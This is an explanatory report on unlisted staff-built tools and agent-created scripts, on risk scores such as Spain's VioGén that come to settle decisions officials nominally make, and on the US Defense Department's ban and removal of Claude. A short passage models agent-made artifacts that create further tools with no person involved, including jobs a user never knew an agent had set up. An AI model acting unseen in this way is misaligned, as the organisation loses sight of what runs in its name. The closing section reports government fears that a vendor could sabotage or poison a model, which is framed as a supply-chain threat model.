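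US agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The discussion of monitoring omits the 2011 warning about user-developed applications. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and lets each bank decide how to control anything the guidance does not cover.

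The new guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

British supervisors expect more. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It recognises "end-user computing", the industry's term for tools that staff build themselves, as part of banks' daily operations. Calculation methods that do not count as models still need documented controls, and a bank should consider applying its model rules to the complex ones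 that materially affect its decisions. A bank's model inventory should compare each model's intended use with its actual use. The Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) left the main expectations in place and told the banks they cover to judge their stress-test models by the same principles.

If the bad-loan spreadsheet only multiplies past loss rates by current balances, a US bank could now reasonably leave it outside its model rules, but a British bank covered by the principles would still need to document its controls. JPMorgan's VaR model would count as a model in both countries. A process like PHE's, which moved data without estimating anything, would probably not count in either, and rules that define tools by how sophisticated their mathematics is will tend to miss such failures.

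### What agents change

A spreadsheet macro takes time and some skill to write, which used to limit how many an office accumulated. Canale and Soulis argue that agents remove this limit, because an employee can describe a small tool in a sentence and have it built. They cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one respondent in three reported that their employer had turned down a software purchase because its own staff could make the product with coding agents. Trials of whether AI speeds up professional programmers have given mixed results. One found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, and an earlier one found that a well-defined task took about half the time. For shadow IT, the relevant comparison is between what a clerk who cannot program can build with an agent and without one.

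Agents also act with their users' privileges. An agent running under a payroll officer's account can generally read whatever she can, install software and schedule nightly jobs. The records may show only that she did these things. When she leaves and the IT department closes her account, everything that runs under it may stop at once, including jobs she never knew the agent had created.

The scripts, automations and connections that agents leave behind are also unlisted tools. Canale and Soulis call these "second-order" shadow IT, to distinguish them from tools that an employee adopts directly. Some of them call a language model and can build more tools without a person's involvement. One security vendor examined the working environments of nearly 10,000 developers and found that half had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents access to a tool or data source. This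 shows that the connections are common, but not that tools are building other tools.

Agents could also make the problem easier to fix. The housing office was stuck because nobody understood the clerk's macro, but an agent can read an old macro, explain it and write a replacement in an afternoon. An institution may therefore have many more unlisted tools and depend less on each of them, though it still has to find a tool before replacing it.

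### When tools multiply faster than anyone removes them

With ordinary shadow IT, the number of unapproved tools levels off. Suppose 100 employees together adopt five tools a month, and 5 per cent of the tools in use disappear each month because staff abandon them or IT removes them. Once there are 100 tools, staff adopt five and five disappear each month, so the total stays at 100.

Canale and Soulis add tools that build other tools. In their model, the number of unapproved artifacts (scripts, automations and the like) in the next month is

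X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

Here X(t) is the number of artifacts in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ artifacts a month. The share of artifacts that disappear each month is δ. A share φ of the artifacts are agentic themselves, and each of those creates σ more a month with nobody involved. The number grows exponentially when

σφ > δ

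that is, when artifacts reproduce faster than the organisation gets rid of them.

Suppose the organisation starts with 2,000 artifacts and 100 of its employees use unapproved agents. Each of these employees creates one artifact every two months, so ρ is 0.5. A fifth of all artifacts are agentic, and each agentic artifact also creates one every two months, so σφ is 0.10. The two columns differ only in how many artifacts disappear.

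| | 5% disappear each month | 15% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts at the start | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Disappear in the first month | −100 | −300 |
| Created by other artifacts | +200 | +200 |
| Created through employees' agents | +50 | +50 |
| After one month | 2,150 | 1,950 |
| After one year | about 4,390 | about 1,540 |
| After two years | about 8,680 | about 1,290 |

The shrinking case eventually settles at 1,000 artifacts, or ten per employee, still ten times as many as in the example without agents. In the growing case, a ban on its own might fail. Even if all 100 employees stopped using unapproved agents on the first day, the existing artifacts would multiply to about 3,590 within a year. At the higher rate of removal, the same ban would cut them to about 1,080 in a year and eventually to almost none.

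Canale and Soulis chose the values they plot in this model to illustrate the possibilities, and do not argue that any organisation has crossed the threshold. The whole result depends on σ, the rate at which artifacts create others unaided, and they know of no measurement of it. If σ is close to zero, the total levels off as it always has. The equation is set up so that growth never stops once the threshold is passed, whereas a real organisation would run out of useful tasks, staff attention or money for computing.

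Another limitation is that the model counts all artifacts equally. A thousand forgotten scripts that rename files may matter less than one that selects which tenants get warning letters, so a rising total does not necessarily mean that dependence is rising.

The model is more useful for showing what removal would require. If 5 per cent of artifacts disappear each month because staff abandon them, the organisation has to remove another 10 per cent deliberately to reach the shrinking case. One vendor's study of its own customers, cited by Canale and Soulis, found that security teams could see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. A team that could see only a third of the artifacts would have to remove 30 per cent of the visible ones every month. The vendor sells discovery tools and may overstate what customers miss, but a team that could see many more of the artifacts would still have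 to remove a lot of them. This is why Canale and Soulis, who also built a detector for unapproved agents, treat finding them as the first step.

### The case for letting staff build

Many researchers who study shadow IT would object to treating removal as the goal. Canale and Soulis acknowledge governance research that treats user-built tools as innovation to be channelled rather than suppressed. The clerk who wrote the rent macro knew the job better than any central IT department, and her macro showed where the official system was failing. If she had been required to ask for approval, she might still be matching payments by hand.

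The evidence against user-built tools is also skewed. JPMorgan's spreadsheets and PHE's templates are well documented because they failed badly, while few people study a spreadsheet that has worked for ten years. Two failures don't show how often such tools fail or how much they save. They do show that a shortcut can harm people other than those who gain from it. JPMorgan's traders benefited from a lower risk figure, but its shareholders bore the loss. The people harmed by the size limit of PHE's templates had never heard of them.

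Organisations can only channel innovation they know about. One study followed 27 shadow systems after their organisations had identified them. The organisations phased some out, replaced others, and let the rest continue under either the IT department or the business unit that used them. Staff who know that their organisation may keep a system it discovers have less reason to hide what they build, but they will hide it if the usual response is a reprimand.

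A reasonable compromise is to leave personal shortcuts alone until someone else relies on them. The rent macro needed no registration while it saved one clerk two hours a week, but once the legal team began sending letters based on it, it needed an owner, a written description and a check against the bank's own totals. PHE's and JPMorgan's processes would have needed the same controls from the first day, because other people already relied on them. The compromise works less well with agents, because one agent's script can start using another's output without any employee noticing that either exists.

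## Advisory scores that end up deciding cases

Advisory tools, unlike home-made macros, usually appear in an institution's inventory, under rules that leave the decision to a human. In practice, the tool's output can still settle the outcome. One clue is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the recommendation. Spanish police officers depart from a risk score for partner violence in about one case in 20. Polish clerks changed an official profile of unemployed people in about one case in 170. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, departed from the bail recommendation more often than they followed it.

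A low override rate does not by itself prove that a tool changed anyone's mind, because officials might have reached the same conclusions without it. The argument that the tool influences them rests on the job making it easier to follow a score than to override it.

### How advice hardens into a decision

A hypothetical caseworker decides which families get emergency housing, and a computer gives each application a priority from 1 to 5. The priority is already filled in when she opens the file, and it stands unless she changes it. In borderline cases, she usually leaves it as it is.

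Her office requires a written reason when she changes a priority, but not when she keeps it. Similarly, New Jersey's bail law, in force since 2017, requires a judge who departs from the recommendation on release to explain why in the order. These rules discourage arbitrary departures, which is a sensible aim, but they also make agreeing less work than disagreeing. They leave auditors with reasons only for the few cases in which somebody disagreed.

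The caseworker has eight hours for 24 applications, or 20 minutes each. A proper check, with calls to the family's landlord and doctor, takes an hour. If she checks three applications that way, she has about 14 minutes for each of the other 21, and writing up a single change to the computer's priorities takes 15. Nobody has told her to accept those priorities, but she has little time to do anything else.

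She also has to think about blame. If she follows the computer and a family comes to harm, the supplier and the managers who bought the tool share the blame with her. If she departs from it, she carries the blame alone. Let h be the chance of serious harm if she follows the priority, k the chance if she departs from it, and s her share of the blame for following. Thinking only of herself, she departs when

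k < s × h

Suppose her share is a quarter and she puts the risk of following at 8 per cent. Departing is safer for her only if it brings the risk below 2 per cent. A departure that cut the family's risk from 8 per cent to 4 would therefore be riskier for her career, even though it would be better for the family.

Her doubts also affect later decisions less than the number does. The priority sets the family's place in the queue, the wording of the letter and the date of the next review. She can write in the notes that the family seems worse off than its priority suggests, but nobody who handles the case after her opens the notes.

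### VioGén, Spain's score for repeat partner violence

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to help police judge whether women who report violence by a partner or former partner are likely to suffer it again. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order containing the current rules.

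After interviewing the woman and, ideally, witnesses, an officer fills in a form. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon or shown extreme jealousy. The program adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and assigns a risk level based on the total. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, listed the thresholds for an earlier version in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). A total of up to 9.353 meant "unappreciated" risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium and up to 45.284 high. Anything higher meant extreme risk. A difference of 0.1, from 21.8 to 21.9, could therefore move a woman from low to medium risk.

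The designers set these cutoffs so that few women who were attacked again would fall in the lowest band and most grave cases would rank above medium. They also wanted the number of women in each band to match the resources available for protecting them. A band therefore reflected police capacity as well as danger, but an officer could not have known this from the word "low".

Officers may never lower the level, but under the current rules they can raise it when they see signs of danger that the form does not capture. The Ministerio del Interior describes the final decision as the officer's own, taken in agreement or disagreement with the system. That is only half true, because an officer who thinks the level is too high must still treat it as a minimum.

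The current version, VioGén-2, has been in force since 30 June 2025. It does not use machine learning, and it has four risk levels instead of five. The ministry dropped the "unappreciated" level, partly because some women with that label later suffered serious attacks.

#### Where the 95 per cent comes from

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep its score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Ten years later, officials gave the same figure to The New York Times, whose investigation The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The following January, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) presented it as the Times's own finding. These may all be the same count. If so, it is older than the 2019 form and much older than VioGén-2. Eticas also says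 at one point that 95 per cent of officers leave the score unchanged, but that is a different claim, since every officer might override one score in 20.

The figure also doesn't capture the judgement officers use when filling in the form. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes how officers using the region's separate tool have to decide whether a man is very jealous or not very jealous. Officers can influence a score through such answers without ever overriding it.

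The consequences of the score are better documented. Each level carries police measures that officers must apply at once, and they may add to these but not leave any out. The level also sets how soon they must assess the woman again: within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, seven days if it is high and 30 if it is medium. At low risk they have 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 if not. The judge and the prosecutor receive a system-generated report that includes the level. After a routine reassessment, they are told the result only if the level has gone up. The law article *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* calls VioGén a "normative technology", and the label fits because the program, like a rule, determines much of what officers must do.

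Raising a case's risk level commits colleagues to patrols and more frequent assessments. In the province of Seville, about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. AlgorithmWatch reports, in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, that few police have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it follow the software blindly.

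#### What the killings show

The Interior Ministry says that partners or former partners have killed 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, but it declined to release their scores. The Times instead used reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022, which gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 had been scored at negligible or low risk.

Women scored in the bottom two bands made up 56 per cent of those killed, but most women get low scores. In 2024, 83 per cent of active cases were in those bands. If that share had held throughout, the other 17 per cent of cases would account for 44 per cent of the killings, and a woman in the higher bands would have been almost four times as likely to be killed as one in the lower bands. Eticas puts the bottom two bands at 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 and 94 per cent in 2015, which would widen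 the difference. The scores did carry information about danger, but they also placed most of the women who died in the group that received little beyond follow-up calls.

The ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It adds that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. Both points are fair. The 98 cases cannot show how many women would have lived if an officer had raised the score, and more women in the higher bands might have died without police protection.

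In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

In Lobna Hemid's case, in 2022, the court departed from VioGén's risk score, but by her lawyer's account police protection still depended on it. VioGén rated her at low risk after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack, and the police sent her home without further protection. A few days later she obtained a restraining order, which her husband ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed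 her seven weeks after the first attack.

Even when VioGén's scores effectively decide cases, the decisions may be better than those officers made without them. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 since 2007, although other policies changed over the same period. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, told the Times that it can help a young, inexperienced officer see a danger he would have missed. The problem is that the police describe the officer's own judgement as a safeguard, when it may have little effect on the outcome.

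### Facial recognition in American policing

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the faces most like the suspect's. American police policies commonly treat a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests* quotes one department's policy that the results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

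Unlike VioGén's safeguard, this one requires a detective to do more work before acting, not to overrule anything. A detective can therefore defeat the policy by acting before finishing that work.

In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial recognition matches without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies, according to the paper's summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. Reporters had identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. Only 23 had records detailed enough to use, according to an extract on Slashdot.

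The Post found the practice in 15 of 23 departments, or 65 per cent. A department counted if it had made even one such arrest, so this is not the share of arrests that lacked other evidence. The share of all 75 departments could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the other 52 had ever made such an arrest, to 89 per cent, if all of them had. The range is wide because few departments keep records of how they use the software. The Post also found that one department had told its officers not to document the lead.

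Defendants often don't learn that police used facial recognition to identify them. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states. It found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a match, and that many of them never knew about the match. Defence lawyers cannot challenge a match they don't know about, so a weak identification may go untested.

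Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four, was one of the people arrested. The detective later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent ties to the crime scene and no history of violent offences. He could not post a $75,000 bond, so he went to jail, and it took him more than two years to clear his name. The Post knew of eight such wrongful arrests. Police failed to check an alibi in six of them, failed to collect other important evidence in five and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) notes that the contradictory evidence included DNA.

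By 2026 the number of known wrongful arrests had passed a dozen, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. One of these cases shows how a lead can come to seem more certain as people pass it on. A bank investigator told police in two Maryland counties that a suspect had been "recognized" as a Ms Williams, "a suspect in" an earlier investigation in a third county. Williams lived in Oklahoma, and her social media posts would have placed her there. The detectives relied on the match and on their own judgment that the two women looked alike in photographs. But the software had picked Williams out because she looked like the suspect, so the detectives' comparison added almost no new evidence.

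Nobody can tell whether the software is usually right. A dozen or so wrongful arrests are known among many hundreds of matches, but these are only the cases in which somebody discovered both the error and the software's part in it.

Some police forces have kept using facial recognition after their city banned or restricted it. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco police had made at least five such requests since the city's 2019 ban, without getting a match. Austin police had received the results of at least 13 searches since 2020, some of them apparently with hits. That is too few to amount to dependence, but it shows that banning a force from using the software may not stop its detectives from using the results. In New Orleans, where a 2022 ordinance allowed only limited searches,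 police received live alerts from a private camera network until the force paused them in 2025.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Poland introduced profiling in its job centres in 2014. A clerk asked each unemployed person questions and entered the answers into a program. The program then assigned one of three profiles, based on how far the person seemed from finding work and how ready they seemed to take it. The profile determined which kinds of help the job centre could offer. People with the third profile, those furthest from work, were eligible for the narrowest range of help, and in some places for almost none.

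Officially the program assisted clerks, who could change its result. They did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Niklas later said that clerks' reasons for rarely changing the result included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two are close to the caseworker's reasons for keeping a priority that she might know is wrong. The third is different because a clerk who thinks the computer is objective doesn't look for errors.

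As in the Basque Country, the override rate probably understates how much discretion clerks used, because they could influence a profile by how they asked questions and recorded answers, without formally disagreeing with the program. Some of the unemployed could also guess which answers would bring more help. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

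### American judges and bail scores

Defaults and written reasons are not enough to make a tool decisive. American bail scores have been backed by both, yet they do not decide most cases. The clearest test is Kentucky, where the law has required judges since 2011 to consider a risk score when they set bail. Release without a money payment became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for anything else.

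Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about nine in ten defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but fewer than a third were. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but it only slightly increased the number of people released, and that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose slightly.

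Like the Polish clerks, the judges had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, which gave them an incentive to agree. But the risk of blame made it safer for them to reject a recommendation to release. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the decision may be in the newspapers the next day, but if the judge sets bail that a harmless defendant cannot pay, the defendant sits in jail and nobody learns that he was harmless.

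Alex Albright's later work on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, supports this reading. She compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made judges markedly more lenient in borderline cases, and she argues this was because a recommendation protected them from blame if a release went wrong. The tool influenced judges when it gave them this protection, but they often ignored it otherwise.

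In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges took notice of risk scores in sentencing but often departed from them, especially by giving young defendants lighter sentences than the scores implied. Young people do reoffend more, so the scores were not obviously wrong, but the judges were also pursuing an aim that the scores left out, since courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

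### Whether departures improve decisions

Frequent overrides of an algorithm do not prove that oversight is good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions in a large American city. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that similar defendants are assigned to stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

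Hiring managers did no better than most of the judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them by their results. Managers could hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, but those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. This suggests that they were following their own tastes more than private knowledge of the applicants.

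The evidence from child protection is more encouraging about discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of abuse were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills at another American agency, where only some teams could see a risk score. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries where teams had the score, although the teams did not simply follow it. They also had a written account of each report, with details that the score did not contain, and they discussed the cases together.

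Discretion seems to help when people have relevant information that the tool lacks, as the best judges and the child-protection teams did. A Spanish officer who has just spent hours with a frightened woman may well have such information too, but a detective comparing two photographs does not.

### Why some officials depart and others do not

People who have that knowledge may not use it. The detectives in the Williams case could have found her alibi online. The cases differ more in the consequences for the person who departed from the advice.

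| | What departing meant | What it cost or gained them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish police** | Raising the risk level | More compulsory work for a busy unit | Kept the score in about 95% of cases, by a count from 2014 |
| **American detectives** | Seeking other evidence before an arrest | Time, and perhaps the suspect | Arrested without it at least once in 15 of 23 departments |
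| **Polish clerks** | Changing the profile | Time, and a supervisor's attention | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| **Kentucky judges** | Setting money bail against a recommendation to release | A stated reason, but less risk of blame | Departed in most cases |

Fear of blame alone does not explain the pattern. A Spanish officer who raises a score is safer from blame if the woman comes to harm, much like a judge who sets bail. Officers rarely raise scores, which suggests that workload and the default matter more in Spain, unless officers agree with most scores. Judges are also harder to discipline than clerks, and their profession expects them to form their own view. In bail hearings, they may also hear a defence lawyer argue about the person the score describes. Spain's domestic violence courts share some of these features, which may be why Lobna Hemid got her restraining order. Stefany González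 Escarraman did not get hers, so an independent judge does not guarantee protection.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the explanation rests on comparing institutions that differ in many other ways. An institution could easily test the explanation, for instance by requiring staff to give a one-line reason for keeping a score as well as for changing it. If staff then changed scores more often, the paperwork required for a change had been causing some of their agreement with the scores.

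Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people should state their own decision before they see the computer's. This would be a stronger remedy because the officer's view would be on record even if she later gave way, and the default would have much less influence. But it would also take time, and an officer looking after 100 women might soon be writing down whatever she expected the computer to produce.

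## The US Defense Department's ban on Claude and its continued use

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That weekend the military used Claude in its attack on Iran. More than six months later the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was still removing Claude.

### Two limits in a contract

According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), whose facts were mostly undisputed. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company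 an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department replied that the law and its own policies already prohibited the uses that worried him.

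Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said the department had many other vendors, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

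Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it", he wrote, but he gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months.

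### What Claude did inside Maven

CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported, citing two sources, that the military had used Claude in the weekend's attack and was still using it. This did not breach the orders, since the phase-out had only just begun. The department did not explain what Claude had done in the attack. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said more generally that the department used Claude to synthesise documents and make logistics more efficient, among other tasks.

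At least some of the wartime use was through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the department. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. On the same screen, an officer can then compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the attack and watching the result. Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

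Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven's tools to a language model, which was Claude until 2026. One tool analyses documents that a user uploads, another provides assistants for particular jobs, and a third lets staff who cannot program build their own functions using the model. An analyst could therefore rely on Claude all day without opening a product by that name. Anyone replacing Claude would presumably have to retest both Palantir's tools and the functions that staff had built.

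Dependence on Claude is hard to separate from dependence on Maven. CSIS cites an unnamed intelligence official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If that is right, removing Claude without replacing it would have cut targeting speed by four-fifths but left it ten times as fast as before Maven. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. But most of that period came before Claude reached classified networks, so the gain probably came from the rest of the system.

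The department depended heavily on Anthropic in the short term. Other vendors existed, as Hegseth had told Amodei, but none could take over immediately. In early March Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Michael later said, "We were single-threaded on one vendor", explaining that connecting a model to a protected network takes far more work than running it on a public cloud. People familiar with the dispute told the news site Defense One that replacing Claude could take three months or longer.

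### The removal memos

On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two laws. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, within 180 days. CBS News dates her memo to 6 March, and Lin dates it to 5 March. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" directly supporting national security operations "where no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

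The clause allowed Claude to stay only in the department's most critical work, where fear of sabotage would give the most reason to remove it. That makes sense if losing Claude would be worse than the risk of keeping it. Applicants also had to show that nothing else could do the job, so a complete file of their applications would be a better record of dependence on Claude than any survey of users.

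The memo reached senior leaders on Monday 9 March. The same day, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget. The department was committing itself to the platform while ordering the removal of its only language model.

Lin temporarily blocked the orders against Anthropic on 26 March, but left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 2 April Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days, moving his deadline from 2 September to 29 September. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The change came a week after the injunction and suggests that the department now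 wanted the removal to look like an ordinary choice of supplier. Officials did not answer the outlet's questions.

Later in April, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which the Defense Department oversees, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had restricted it to around 40 organisations because it could attack computer systems. One of the outlet's two sources said its use was also spreading within the department. It is unclear how the NSA used the model, though other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A phase-out can explain why Claude stayed in Maven, but not why an agency would adopt a new Anthropic model after the ban.

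### Why contractors struggled to list their uses

Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after Davies's second memo. On 9 July, another 49 days later, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those that first heard then had 23 days to report their use of Claude and 31 more to remove it.

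Claude could be difficult to find because software companies build on one another's products. Suppose a firm that repairs aircraft uses a scheduling program whose maker bought its search function from a third company, and that function sends questions to Claude. The repair firm has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that it uses Claude. To find out, it would have to ask the program's maker, who would have to ask the third company. Breaking Defense notes that such an inventory can be complex even before anyone starts removing code the business depends on.

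Contractors also had to decide which products the ban covered. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance for products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. A navigation program written partly with Claude in 2025, for example, would not need Claude to run. The contractor could easily stop using the model, but it might be unable to trace every line Claude had written if nobody had kept a record.

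The department collected the answers through an online form that contractors filled in themselves. Searching thoroughly left a firm with more code to replace, and one that searched badly could report very little without lying. The totals would therefore be hard to interpret without an independent check.

Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", three days after the president ordered it to stop using Claude. Lin's account does not record how switching Claude off at short notice affected these agencies' work.

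### How far the removal got

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Hegseth's original six months had already run out. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either.

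If Michael was right, the department depended heavily on Claude in Maven in March but no longer did by the summer. His account needs checking, though, because he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that called it a threat, so he had a stake in the replacement going well. The 90 per cent might refer to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10 per cent might include the hardest work. Users' preferences are also a poor test of an intelligence tool, since a faster summary can leave out something important. A better test would be to give both models the same past reports and compare what each one missed.

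Another US official at the same conference paid privately for Claude and said it could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect AI to their email. That platform is separate from Maven, so the remark does not contradict Michael. It shows that a department can remove a product from its networks while its staff still prefer it and pay for it at home.

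### Two courts, two designations

The two designations rested on different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. Lin ruled on the first on 27 August. The law she applied covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national-security system, secretly add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Michael had warned in a 2 March memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

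Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic cannot reach it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She ruled against the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the department remained free to choose another supplier.

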